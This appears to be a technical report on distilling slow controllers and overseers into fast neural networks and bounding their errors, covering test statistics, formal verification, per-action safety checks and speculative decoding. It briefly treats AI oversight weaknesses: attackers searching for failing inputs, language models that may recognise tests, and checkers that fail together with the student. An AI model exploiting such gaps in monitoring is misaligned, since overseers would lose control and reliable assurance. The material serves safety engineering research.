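The designers need 459 runs without a failure to support a failure rate below 1%, and about 4.6 million to support a rate below one in a million. By the same calculation, the 500,000 clean runs of Yu and colleagues support a violation rate below about one in 109,000. If one run failed, the designers would need about 6.6 million runs in total to support a rate below one in a million. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2.6 trillion runs for that rate, even without a failure, because its margin would have to shrink to one millionth.

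Even 4.6 million runs can be too many. If a reactor run took 100 steps on average, the slow teacher would have to compute 460 million actions, which would take one processor about ten years. If the designers checked only whether the reactor stayed within its limits, they wouldn't need the teacher's actions, and computing the network's would take about 16 days.

Measuring a small failure rate takes more test cases than showing that it lies below some limit. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a standard approximation for the width of the confidence interval. By this formula, estimating a rate of one in a million to within half its value, at 95% confidence, takes about 15 million random test cases. Someone or something also has to judge whether each result is correct. A simulator can do this for a reactor, but if the student copies a slow human overseer, the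 overseer would have to review every case.

Language models receive so many queries that even one failure in a million can matter. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes building evaluation sets of billions of queries as intractable, and extrapolates from smaller ones. The method takes the probability that each test query elicits the unwanted behaviour, and uses the pattern among the highest probabilities to predict how the risk grows with the number of queries. This requires far fewer tests, but it assumes that the pattern continues beyond the data and that the test queries resemble future ones. The result is a forecast, so it could not replace the bound in a safety proof.

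### When use differs from the test

All these guarantees apply to the distribution from which the test cases were drawn. Hertneck and colleagues made every admissible starting state equally likely. Suppose a real plant always starts in a corner that makes up 1% of those states. If all the failures lie in that corner, every start could fail even though the guarantee was correct. More generally, if no starting state is more than c times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most c times the limit established by the test.

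Another measure of the difference is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The failure rate can rise by at most this distance. If the tested limit is 1% and the distance is 0.05, the failure rate in use is at most 6%. But if the tested limit is one in a million, a distance of only 0.001 raises the limit to about one in a thousand. Millions of test runs therefore help little unless the designers know the conditions of use with similar precision.

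In the kite study, the student's error depended strongly on which states were used to test it. Networks trained on states from the teacher's flights had a mean squared error of 0.0087 on other states from such flights, but 0.2105 on states drawn at random from the whole feasible range. Karg and colleagues do not consider the larger error critical, because the student will fly only near the teacher's usual paths. But a fault could push the kite away from those paths, into states where the student is much less accurate.

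They also tested the student with the 4-metre margin under three other distributions of wind speeds, starting positions and aerodynamic properties, two of which included values beyond the range the teacher had planned for. The kite broke its limit in one, one and three of 1,388 runs, so the student would have passed all three tests. But in the distribution with the longest tail, the fourth-worst run had only 4 centimetres to spare, compared with 32 in the original test. The results suggest that the student can handle moderate changes in conditions, but they cannot reveal errors in the simulator, which was the same in every test.

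Test cases for language models are often deliberately unlike ordinary use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often a particular user will encounter one. Benchmarks of difficult, selected tasks are closer to the first kind, so their scores do not establish reliability in use. Finding and fixing many faults may not improve reliability much. For example, removing 100 faults that each cause one failure in 5,000 years prevents only 0.02 failures a year.

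Tests that look for faults can still support an estimate if the analysis corrects for how often each case occurs in use. For example, if a kind of request is 100 times as common in the test as in use, each failure on it should count as one hundredth of a failure. This requires knowing both frequencies. It also assumes that the student behaves the same in use as in the test, which is true of a fixed network in a reactor but may not be of a language model that can recognise tests.

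No such correction works against an attacker, who can choose the same bad input every time. If one input in a million causes a failure, an attacker with a copy of the student would find one after a million random attempts on average, and a directed search could be much faster. Language models are more exposed to this than reactor controllers, because anyone with access to a language model can choose its input, while few people can set a reactor's starting temperature.

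Designers can also run directed searches, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* mentions optimising for rare behaviours during evaluation as an alternative to its own method. A search that finds a failure proves that it exists and may help engineers fix it, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that a more skilful or patient attacker would find none either. To rule out such an attack, designers would need a bound that holds for every input the attacker could choose.

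## Can the error be bounded at every state?

A machine's state varies continuously, so no finite set of tests can include every state it might reach. To bound the error everywhere, engineers also need a way to rule out large errors between tested states. One method uses limits on how sharply the teacher's and the student's actions can change as the state changes. Another describes both policies as equations and inequalities and uses a solver to search for the state where they disagree most.

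### From training examples to every state

Suppose the student matches its teacher closely at a training example x\*, and the machine is in a state x at a distance r from it. Between x\* and x, the teacher's action can change by at most L_T r, where L_T is the teacher's Lipschitz constant, and the student's by at most L_S r. Alsmeier and colleagues split the error at x into three differences:

κ(x) − κ_NN(x) = [κ(x) − κ(x\*)] + [κ(x\*) − κ_NN(x\*)] + [κ_NN(x\*) − κ_NN(x)].

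The middle bracket is the student's error at the training example, which is at most some value ε_D. The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes (the triangle inequality), so

‖κ(x) − κ_NN(x)‖ ≤ (L_T + L_S) r + ε_D.

If the error budget is ε, the student is therefore within budget at every state that has a training example within the distance

δ = (ε − ε_D) / (L_T + L_S).

Designers can choose the budget first, calculate δ, and then lay out the examples so that every state is within δ of at least one. After training, they measure ε_D by running the student on every example.

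### Six million examples for four concentrations

In Alsmeier and colleagues' four-concentration reactor, the controller sets the concentration of a feed between 1.00 and 1.50 moles per litre. They chose a budget of 0.05, a tenth of that range, and allowed an error of 0.01 at the training examples. They estimated the teacher's Lipschitz constant at 3.1531 and capped the student's at 3.5, which gives

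δ = (0.05 − 0.01) / (3.1531 + 3.5) ≈ 0.0060.

Each concentration has an allowed range of width 0.4, so a grid with this spacing has about 67 points per axis and about 20 million in total. Only about a third of them lie in the region the guarantee covers, and the final training set had 6,417,883 examples. The teacher would need about 37 hours to compute these examples at 21 milliseconds each.

The student had three layers of 32 neurons. Its largest error at any training example was 0.0014, well below the permitted 0.01. Alsmeier and colleagues then simulated the reactor from 100 new starting states for 160 steps each and compared the two policies at all 16,000 states. The largest error was 0.00086, and the reactor stayed within its limits. The student averaged 0.59 milliseconds per action, about 35 times faster than the teacher's 20.73.

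The largest error they observed was 58 times smaller than the budget. The bound is this loose because it assumes the two policies move apart at their maximum rates between examples, whereas a well-trained student's actions rise and fall with the teacher's. A smaller budget would restrict the teacher less. But to prove a budget of 0.001 the same way, the designers would need a grid 40 times finer, with 2.56 million times as many examples, even if the student matched every example perfectly.

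Better training can somewhat reduce the number of examples needed. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues, 2025) trains the student to match both the teacher's action and its slope at each example. On a simulated pendulum, this lowered the largest error at the examples and the student's Lipschitz constant, and either improvement allows wider spacing between examples. The method does not change the teacher's Lipschitz constant.

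### Weak points of the coverage proof

The student's Lipschitz constant has a guaranteed upper bound. Alsmeier and colleagues compute this bound by multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. During training, they adjusted the weights to keep the bound below 3.5, and it ended at 3.4999.

The teacher's constant is less certain. They measured how steeply the teacher's action changes at 10,000 states and used the largest value, with no safety margin. Spread over four dimensions, 10,000 states amount to about ten per axis, so the sample could have missed a small region where the action changes faster. Because the student fits its examples better than the design required, the proof would still hold if the true constant were as high as 4.6. Above that, it would no longer rule out an error larger than the budget somewhere between the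 examples.

The nearest example must also lie in the same smooth region as the state. A planner's action usually changes smoothly while the same limits restrict its plan. When a different limit starts to restrict the plan, the slope can change abruptly, and in some nonlinear problems the action itself can jump. For example, a vehicle heading straight for an obstacle might steer left from one position and right from another a centimetre away. If the nearest example is on the other side of such a jump, it gives no useful information about what the teacher would do at this state.

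The 2025 paper avoids this difficulty by assuming one Lipschitz constant for the whole region. The later work allows teachers that are smooth only in pieces, but Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the pieces can have any shape, so even closely spaced examples may not include one in the same piece as a given state. Their result holds only if each state has such an example.

A jump in the teacher's action also limits how closely a student can match it, because a standard neural network's output is continuous. If the jump is more than twice the error budget, the student must exceed the budget at some states next to the jump, however many examples it has trained on.

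Some engineers replace the network with a kernel interpolant, a weighted sum of smooth functions centred on the examples. According to Alsmeier and colleagues, this can give an error bound for every state by construction. But the method assumes that the teacher belongs to a particular family of smooth functions, and the designers still have to supply a limit on how rough it is.

### Searching for the largest disagreement

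If the teacher plans with a linear model, engineers can bound the error without estimating a constant. In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) solve an optimisation problem to find the state where the two policies' actions differ most. The difference at that state is the worst-case error.

Their method suits networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). These are neurons that output their input x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The rule has a kink at 0, so linear conditions alone cannot describe it. Schwan and colleagues add a binary variable β, which must be either 0 or 1, to select one side of the kink. If x lies between −2 and 3, the output u has to satisfy

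u ≥ 0,  u ≥ x,  u ≤ x + 2(1 − β),  u ≤ 3β.

When β is 1, the conditions u ≥ x and u ≤ x force u = x, and u ≥ 0 rules out negative inputs. When β is 0, the conditions u ≥ 0 and u ≤ 0 force u = 0, and u ≥ x rules out positive inputs. A network of 100 such neurons becomes about 400 linear conditions with 100 binary variables.

The teacher has to fit the same form. With a linear model, linear limits and a quadratic cost, a plan is optimal exactly when it satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a set of equations and inequalities. For each limit, another binary variable records whether the plan reaches it or has room to spare.

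Trying every combination of binary variables would usually take far too long, so a solver begins by letting each β take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is easy to solve, but it allows outputs that the network can't produce. At an input of 0, for example, the neuron above could output anything up to 1.2, when its true output is 0. Because the relaxed problem also allows every true output, its answer is an upper limit on the worst-case error.

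The solver then splits the problem into a case where one β is 0 and a case where it is 1, and calculates a new upper limit for each. If a case's limit is below an error that the solver has already found at a real state, the solver discards that case and every combination in it. The search ends when no remaining case could contain a larger error. This procedure is called branch and bound.

The search also finds the state with the largest error. If that error is too large, *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) suggests adding the state to the training data and retraining.

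### A power converter with a budget of 0.1

Schwan and colleagues applied the method to a converter that changes one direct-current voltage into another. The state consists of a current and a voltage. The action is the duty cycle, the fraction of time a switch stays on, which ranges from 0 to 1. They designed a teacher that tolerates errors of up to 0.1 and trained a network with two layers of 50 neurons on 5,000 examples. The solver then searched all the states in which the teacher has a plan.

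The largest disagreement was 0.073. In the model, the student is therefore guaranteed to keep current and voltage within their limits from every one of those states, not just with high probability. It also brings the converter into a small region around its target, where a simple backup rule takes over. The 5,000 examples were enough because they serve only to train the student. The proof relies instead on the search, which covers the states between them.

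The remaining 0.027 has to cover every other disturbance to the action. In a real converter, switching distorts the action, and Schwan and colleagues note that engineers would normally reserve this kind of margin for that distortion. Their proof uses the margin only to absorb the student's error.

They also examined another student, whose teacher had no margin. The student's worst error was 0.24, at zero current and 6.79 volts, close to the upper limit of 7. Since there was no budget to compare this with, they tested stability directly. The solver searched for a state in which the student's action fails to reduce the cost of the teacher's best plan by a required amount. It found none, which proved that the converter approaches its target when it starts within some region around that target. The region is smaller than the one in which the teacher has a plan, and Schwan and colleagues could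 only approximate its extent. They ran this student on an inexpensive microcontroller, where computing each action took at most 27.5 of the 100 microseconds available.

### Stability without a planned margin

Fabiani and Goulart also start from an ordinary teacher, which does not plan within tightened limits. They prove that if the worst-case error is below a threshold, the system stays within its state limits and reaches a neighbourhood of its target. The guarantee holds only for starting states in a region that fits inside those limits.

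The system reaches the target itself only if the error shrinks to zero as the state approaches the target, so Fabiani and Goulart also limit the Lipschitz constant of the error near the target. They compute both the worst-case error and this constant exactly by mixed-integer programming. The same technique gives the exact Lipschitz constant of the teacher, which Alsmeier and colleagues had to estimate for their reactor. But the technique works only for teachers with a linear model, so it can't be used for the reactor, which is nonlinear.

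Fabiani and Goulart's test systems were rows of two to four masses joined by springs and dampers. The systems had four to eight state variables, and the networks had 41 to 73 neurons. Computing the worst-case error took between 13 seconds and 35 minutes on a laptop, and the error was below its threshold in all six cases. They also tried to calculate and store the teacher's exact answer for every state, which would have made a student unnecessary. This took 2 and 13 minutes in the two easiest cases, and they stopped the other four calculations after an hour.

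The condition near the target failed in two of the six cases, by factors of about 11 and 8. Yet in simulation, those two students performed almost exactly as well as their teachers.

Schwan and colleagues tried the same conditions on a simple moving mass. Their larger students had errors below 0.1673, which was enough to show that the mass would reach a neighbourhood of its target. None had an error below 0.0010, the threshold for showing that the mass would reach the target itself. Most of the students passed the direct test of stability, including some small ones whose errors were above both thresholds.

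*Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2022) extends the exact calculation to linear systems whose coefficients vary within known limits, and to teachers other than MPC.

In *Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks*, Drummond, Duncan and colleagues (2022) describe the neurons and the teacher with quadratic inequalities that the true values always satisfy, instead of using binary variables. They then compute the smallest error bound that follows from these inequalities by solving a semidefinite program, a type of problem in which any local optimum is also a global one. The bound may be larger than the true worst-case error, but the method also works for smooth neurons, which have no kink to encode with binary variables. Drummond and colleagues tested it on networks with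 3 to 100 neurons in the hidden layer.

### How the cost grows

If each of n state variables has a range of width R, covering the whole state space takes on the order of (R/δ)ⁿ examples. The table applies this formula at the reactor's spacing of about 67 points per axis, assuming the teacher always takes 21 milliseconds per action.

| State variables | Grid points | Teacher's computing time |
|---|---|---|
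| 2 | 4,400 | 1.5 minutes |
| 4 | 20 million | 5 days |
| 6 | 87 billion | 57 years |
| 8 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 250,000 years |

Nubert and colleagues' robot arm had 11 inputs, so a grid at this spacing would need about 10²⁰ points. Their training set had 50 million examples, which would make a grid with only five points per axis.

The time an exact search takes depends far more on the size of the student than on the number of state variables. Fabiani and Goulart found that adding state variables had only a weak effect when they held the number of actions fixed. Each additional neuron, however, can double the number of combinations, so 100 neurons can produce 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The solver discards nearly all of them without examining each one, but Schwan and colleagues still found that solution times grew exponentially with the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. A teacher that plans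 further ahead has more limits to satisfy, and each limit adds a binary variable.

In *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, Sosnin and Tsay (2024) tested how often such a search finishes. They trained 200 students of a teacher with four state variables. Half had six layers of 10 neurons, and half had a single layer of 60. The solver had an hour and up to 32 processor threads for each student. It found the worst-case error for 63 to 73 of the 100 deep networks and 19 to 25 of the 100 wide ones.

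The number of problems solved depended on how tightly Sosnin and Tsay had bounded each neuron's input beforehand. If the bounds in the earlier example had been −20 and 30 instead of −2 and 3, the permissive problem would have allowed an output of 12 at an input of 0, and the solver would have been able to discard fewer cases. But even the tightest possible bounds left many problems unsolved. Sosnin and Tsay infer that much of the difficulty came from the description of the teacher, which these bounds do not affect.

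They then removed the teacher and asked only how far the student could take the system in a given direction within four steps. The solver now finished for all 100 wide networks and, with the tightest bounds, for all 100 deep ones. Verifying that a student is safe may therefore be easier than verifying that it agrees with its teacher. But engineers need equations for the system to calculate where a student will take it.

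The power converter's student, with 100 hidden neurons, is among the largest in these studies with an exact worst-case error. Specialised tools can work on far larger networks when the question is narrower. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest between such tools. Its test problems include vision transformers and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters in its standard form. A typical problem is to determine whether any change up to a given size in one image could alter the network's classification. Such a proof covers only inputs close to that image, and it involves no teacher.

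The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, passes upper and lower bounds from layer to layer. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. It uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem".

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds every result. A case very close to the boundary can therefore count as a failure on one computer and not on another, so the competition checks every reported failure with one fixed version of the software. An engineer relying on such a proof would want the worst-case error to be clearly below the budget.

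### What this implies for language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token texts. An overseer who judged one every second would need about four million years to judge them all.

Coverage reduces the number of examples only if similar inputs lead to similar actions. In text, one word can rightly reverse the overseer's verdict, as in "delete the backups" and "never delete the backups". An example would therefore often reveal nothing about the texts closest to it.

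Exact search is hard to apply to large networks. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, but it evaluates 36,864 neurons in its feed-forward layers for every token. That is several hundred times as many neurons as the power converter's student has. GPT-2's neurons are also not ReLUs, and other parts of the model multiply variables together, so linear conditions with binary variables could only approximate it.

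The search also needs a mathematical description of the teacher, so a faster solver alone would not be enough. No one has such a description of a person's or a committee's judgment. If the teacher is a language model that reasons at length before it answers, its computation can in principle be written as equations. But the equations would have to describe thousands of successive steps, which would make the teacher even harder to encode than the student.

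A narrower proof, like those in the competition, could show that a model's verdict on one text stays the same under any small change to the numbers that represent the text's words. But most such changes do not correspond to any real text, and a paraphrase may change the numbers a great deal. The proof would also not show that the overseer would have given the same verdict.

An exact bound is more realistic for decisions that depend on only a few numbers. Suppose an AI agent needs approval for its payments, and a slow planner sets the largest permitted payment from the account balance, the bills due and recent spending. If the planner uses a linear model, a student with 50 neurons could copy it, and a solver could find the student's largest error. But if a language model extracts those numbers from emails and invoices, the bound applies only to the extracted numbers. If the language model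 misreads an invoice, the student could match the planner exactly and still approve a payment the account cannot cover.

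## Can checking each action make a bound on the student unnecessary?

A bound on the student's error has to cover every state the machine might reach. But a running machine is in only one state at a time, so a computer may be able to check the student's decision there before applying it. Hose and colleagues built such a check for MPC. Their guarantee doesn't require a limit on the approximation error, so it would hold even for an untrained network.

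### Keeping the last safe plan

Their student outputs a whole plan, with one action for each of the next N steps. The algorithm also stores a plan that it knows to be admissible. At each step, it works as follows:

1. Measure the state and compute the student's new plan.
2. Simulate the new plan with the model, to see whether it satisfies every constraint and ends in the terminal set.
3. If it does, choose the cheaper of the new plan and the stored one. Otherwise, choose the stored plan.
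4. Apply the first action of the chosen plan.
5. Remove that action, add one action from the backup rule at the end, and store the result for the next step.

When the vehicle is so near the wall that only full braking, at 0.25 per step, can still stop it in time, a student plan that starts by braking at 0.24 fails the check. The vehicle then follows its stored plan and stops at the wall.

The safety proof is by induction and does not depend on the student's error. The first stored plan is admissible by assumption. If the stored plan is admissible at step t, so is the chosen plan, because it is either the stored plan or one that has passed the check. Its first action keeps the machine within its limits and, if the model is exact, brings it to the predicted state. As in ordinary MPC, the rest of the plan followed by one backup action is admissible from that state, and it becomes the stored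 plan for step t + 1.

The cost comparison makes the machine approach its target. Removing the first action from a plan also removes that step's cost, and the usual conditions on the backup rule ensure that the added action doesn't cancel this reduction. A new plan must cost no more than the stored one, so the cost of the chosen plan falls at every step by at least the cost of the step just taken. The total can't drop below zero, so the cost per step must shrink towards zero and the machine converges to its target.

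### A quadcopter and a reactor

Hose and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadcopter that flies near a wall. The quadcopter has ten state variables, so the 9.6 million training examples would make a grid with about five points per variable, far too few to prove an error bound by covering the state space. In new states, the network's plan was admissible 72% of the time.

When the quadcopter always followed the network, it stayed within its limits in 84.8% of runs. In one of the failed runs, the network's plans were admissible for the first 0.6 seconds, and the quadcopter hit the wall 0.3 seconds later. With the check, the quadcopter used its stored plan for three steps and avoided the wall. Every run with the check was safe, and the quadcopter used the stored plan in only 8.16% of steps. The network and the simulation together took 0.211 milliseconds, while the solver took 1,592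 milliseconds, about 7,500 times as long. The check is faster because it simulates one plan, whereas a solver simulates and improves a plan many times.

In a second test, on a chemical reactor, the algorithm used the stored plan in 48.8% of steps, although the network alone had kept 99.9% of runs safe. Of the rejected plans, 99.9% failed the cost comparison, and only 0.2% would have broken a limit on the state. The algorithm therefore rejected many harmless plans because of their cost.

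*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* explains that this happens because both plans have almost zero cost near the target, so a negligible difference can lead to a rejection. The method therefore allows a new plan's cost to exceed the stored plan's by up to 90% of the previous step's cost. The total cost still falls by at least 10% of that step's cost, which is enough to prove convergence. This tolerance raised the share of the student's plans that the controller applied from 4.4% to 97.1% on a simulated robot arm, and from 35.7% to 98.3% on a vehicle that had to avoid obstacles.

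The same work trains the student without having it copy a teacher's plans. Training uses the model to simulate each plan the student produces, and penalises high costs, broken constraints and failure to improve on the plan that would be stored. Training each student took 0.2 to 1.7 hours on a graphics processor. For their quadcopter, Hose and colleagues had needed about 4,100 processor-core hours to compute the examples and another 37 hours to train the network. The new students broke a constraint in 0.6% to 7.0% of runs without the check and in none with it.

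A student may add little if the first plan is already good. When simulated machines followed the solver's initial plan without a student, their average cost was at most 1.59% higher than when the solver replanned at every step. For the robot arm, adding the student made the result slightly worse. When the first plan was deliberately poor, the extra cost was 11% to 71% without a student and 0.1% to 5.3% with one. In all these tests the simulated machine matched the model exactly, so plans never became outdated. On a real machine, unexpected disturbances would make replanning more valuable, but they would also undermine the proof.

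The induction also needs a first admissible plan, which is easy to find for a machine that starts at rest in a safe position. Wang and colleagues point out that in other cases, finding one may require the slow solver that the student was meant to replace.

### Using the safe part of an unsafe plan

Hose and colleagues' check rejects a whole plan even if only its last step is unsafe. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) describes a method that can still use the safe part. The vehicle follows the proposed path until a switching time, then retreats to a region where a backup controller can keep it safe indefinitely. The algorithm simulates the resulting trajectory for different switching times and commits to the best one that stays safe until it reaches the region. If there is none, the vehicle continues on the trajectory it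 committed to before.

Agrawal and Panagou simulated three aircraft flying in formation through an area with 24 danger zones. The followers could retreat onto the leader's path, which a planner had found beforehand in about 13 seconds. Computing the flight then took 3.61 seconds in total, compared with 302.65 seconds for a method that repeatedly optimised each path. No aircraft entered a danger zone under Agrawal and Panagou's method, but some did under the optimiser, which was not guaranteed to find a safe path every time. Much of this advantage comes from having a safe path to retreat to before the flight begins.

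### Repairing the student's output

A controller can replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one (projection). Suppose a vehicle must brake at 0.10 or more to remain safe, and the student chooses 0.08. Projection changes this to 0.10, whereas switching to a stored plan might mean braking at 0.20. Projection stays closer to the student's choice, but it requires a description of the safe actions in every state. Engineers can compute one for some linear systems, but Hose and colleagues note that this is difficult for general nonlinear systems.

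Projection can be unsafe when the safety conditions are incomplete. Agrawal and Panagou also tested a controller that changes each action as little as possible to satisfy a set of safety conditions. These conditions did not properly account for the aircraft's limits on speed and turning, so at times no action satisfied them all, and some aircraft entered danger zones.

A controller can also search for the nearest safe plan, but this again requires an optimiser, whose computing time has no fixed limit. Wang and colleagues repair the student's plan by solving a series of simpler, convex problems. Under certain local assumptions, the repaired plan comes closer and closer to satisfying the constraints, but satisfies them exactly only in the limit.

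The most cautious option is to use the student's plan only as the solver's first guess (a warm start). The solver still enforces every constraint, so a bad guess can slow the solver but cannot make an accepted plan unsafe. But the speedup is much smaller. Hose and colleagues cite earlier work in which warm starts made solvers about twice as fast, and a study of nonlinear systems in which warm starts increased average computing time.

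### Drafting text for a slower model

Speculative decoding uses a similar check for language models, but the teacher does the checking. Two teams developed it independently: Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then draws one at random. Let p(x) be the teacher's probability for token x and q(x) the student's. The student drafts a few tokens, and the teacher computes its own probabilities for all of them in a single pass. The algorithm then goes through the draft from left to right and keeps each token with probability

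min(1, p(x)/q(x)).

At the first rejection, the algorithm discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). The replacement is therefore always a token to which the student gave less probability than the teacher did. If the algorithm keeps the whole draft, it adds one more token drawn from the teacher's distribution.

Suppose there are only two tokens, "approve" and "refuse". The teacher approves a request with probability 0.6, and the student with probability 0.8. The algorithm always keeps a draft of "refuse", because the teacher is more likely than the student to refuse. It keeps a draft of "approve" with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and otherwise replaces it with "refuse".

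| | Approve | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability, p | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Student's probability, q | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a draft that the algorithm keeps | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a replacement | 0 | 0.2 |
| Final probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The final probabilities are exactly the teacher's. The algorithm keeps 80% of drafts, which is one minus the total variation distance between the two distributions, ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2.

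Both results hold for any number of tokens. The chance that the student drafts x and the algorithm keeps it is q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals the smaller of p(x) and q(x). If q(x) is smaller, a gap of p(x) − q(x) remains, and the replacement step fills it exactly. The acceptance rate is the sum of these smaller values over all tokens, which equals one minus the total variation distance.

As with the stored plan, the guarantee holds for any student, even one that chooses tokens at random. A larger error in the student only slows generation. *TVP* (Sharma, 2026) therefore trains drafting models to have more of their tokens accepted. Fine-tuning existing models this way increased the average number of accepted tokens by 9.8% compared with standard training.

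### Faster text, but no less work for the teacher

Checking a draft saves time because much of the time a large model takes to generate a token goes into moving its weights from memory. Once the weights are loaded, the hardware can evaluate several tokens in about the same time as one.

If the algorithm keeps each drafted token with probability α, independently of the others, a draft of γ tokens yields on average

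(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens per pass of the teacher. With α = 0.8 and γ = 5, this is 3.69. Text then appears up to 3.69 times as fast, if the student's own computing time is negligible. But the teacher evaluates six positions in each pass, so it does 6/3.69 = 1.63 times as much arithmetic per token as it would without the student.

Chen and colleagues used a student with 4 billion parameters to draft for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion. The time per token fell from 14.1 milliseconds to 5.73 on a programming test and to 7.52 on news summaries, while quality stayed about the same. The gain shrinks when the hardware is busy. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of this method in widely used serving software. For one model, the speed-up fell from 1.73 times to 1.21 times as the number of requests processed together rose from 1 to 128.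 The teacher's checks took up most of the running time.

In practice, the output is exact only up to rounding. Liu and colleagues found that speculative decoding sometimes changed the length of answers, but changing the number of simultaneous requests did too, even without speculative decoding.

A human overseer could not check drafts this way. Reading six proposed actions takes a person about six times as long as reading one, and a person cannot supply an exact probability for each. Even if the overseer is a language model, speculative decoding does not reduce the number of decisions it must evaluate. The method therefore helps when the overseer is slow because it generates text one token at a time, but not when it can evaluate only a limited number of decisions.

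### Relaxing the check

Developers can gain more speed by accepting some drafts that the exact rule would reject. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) compares several ways to do this. One divides the acceptance ratio by a number ℓ below 1, so the algorithm keeps a token with probability min(1, p(x)/(ℓq(x))). With ℓ = 0.5, the algorithm would keep every draft in the two-token example, so it would approve 80% of such requests, as the student does.

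This rule still limits serious errors, because no token x can appear with probability above p(x)/ℓ. If the teacher would produce a dangerous token with probability 0.001, the relaxed rule with ℓ = 0.5 produces it with probability at most 0.002, whatever probability the student assigns it. On a programming benchmark, variants with this cap solved 75% to 76% of problems and accepted about 5.5 tokens per step. Variants without it accepted 6 to 9 tokens per step but solved only 50% to 66% of problems.

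Another kind of rule accepts any token to which the teacher assigns a high enough probability. The student then chooses among the permitted tokens. Accuracy was lower than when the teacher sampled from the same permitted tokens, by 0.38 percentage points on grade-school mathematics and 6.67 points on competition problems. Tokens that each pass the check can still form a worse argument than the teacher would have produced.

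### Checking whole actions

The same idea can speed up AI agents, which act through tools such as search engines and databases. In *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025), a fast model predicts a slow agent's next action and starts it while the slow agent is still deciding. The system commits to the result only if the prediction matches the slow agent's choice. The fast model predicted up to 55% of actions correctly, which reduced waiting time by up to 20%.

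A rejected token disappears, but an action can have effects before the slow agent rejects it. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) therefore starts predicted actions early only if they are on a list of read-only operations, such as looking up a database record. Operations with irreversible effects have to wait.

In *LEAP* (2026), a small model predicts the action that a slow agent would choose after reasoning, and the system executes only the actions the slow agent chooses. This guarantee covers each action but not the whole run, because a rounding difference can change one action and put the agent in a different situation, where its later actions may also differ.

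### What a check without the teacher needs

Speculative decoding gives the student's output the same distribution as the teacher's, but it does not predict the output's consequences. If the teacher would approve a harmful request one time in a thousand, so will the combined system. Hose and colleagues' check does predict consequences, and it does not need the teacher while the machine is running, but its conditions are harder to meet outside control engineering.

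The check must finish before the action is due. Hose and colleagues can simulate a second of flight in 0.146 milliseconds because they have the quadcopter's equations. For an AI agent that writes software, running the program on a set of tests in an isolated environment may be a reasonable substitute, although it reveals only the faults the tests cover. No comparable simulation exists for an agent that gives medical or financial advice.

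A fast model trained to recognise dangerous actions could do the checking, but it would also make errors. Suppose one proposed action in 1,000 is unsafe and the checker misses one unsafe action in 100. If these errors are independent, one action in 100,000 will be unsafe and pass the check. But if the student and the checker learned from the same overseer's judgments, they may well fail in the same cases, and the rate could approach one in 1,000.

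A safe fallback must also be available at every step. For a chatbot, refusing to answer may be enough. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may leave them unusable. The agent could prepare a fallback by copying the records first and confirming that it can restore them. It can't do this for actions that are impossible to undo, such as sending an email that someone has already read.

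Finally, the predictions must be accurate, because the induction assumes that each action leads exactly to the predicted state. Hose and colleagues leave model errors to future work. Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, allow for a quadrotor whose physical properties are uncertain. Their controller checks a plan against every combination of properties and disturbances within known bounds, and keeps a tube around the path within the limits. It can also fly manoeuvres that reveal more about those properties, if they pass the same check, and then reduce its margins.

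Checking each action removes the need for a bound on the student's error, but if the check relies on an inexact model, the model's error still needs a bound. Naveed and colleagues can specify a range for a quadrotor's properties. For an agent that negotiates with a supplier, a language model could simulate the supplier's replies, but no one knows how far the real replies might differ.

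## How do small errors grow over many steps?

A low error on the teacher's runs can be misleading, because one mistake may put the student somewhere the teacher would never have gone, as happened to the vehicle near the wall. If the student's training data contain nothing similar, the student is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the teacher's path. Researchers call this compounding error.

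Control engineers use error budgets and widening margins to allow for the growth of small errors. But if the teacher is a person or a language model, designers may know only the distilled policy's average error on the teacher's runs. How much they can infer from that average depends largely on whether the system can recover from a mistake.

### Mistakes that cost the rest of the run

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the damage can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a run has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. On the teacher's runs, the student would choose a different action from the teacher in a fraction ε of the steps.

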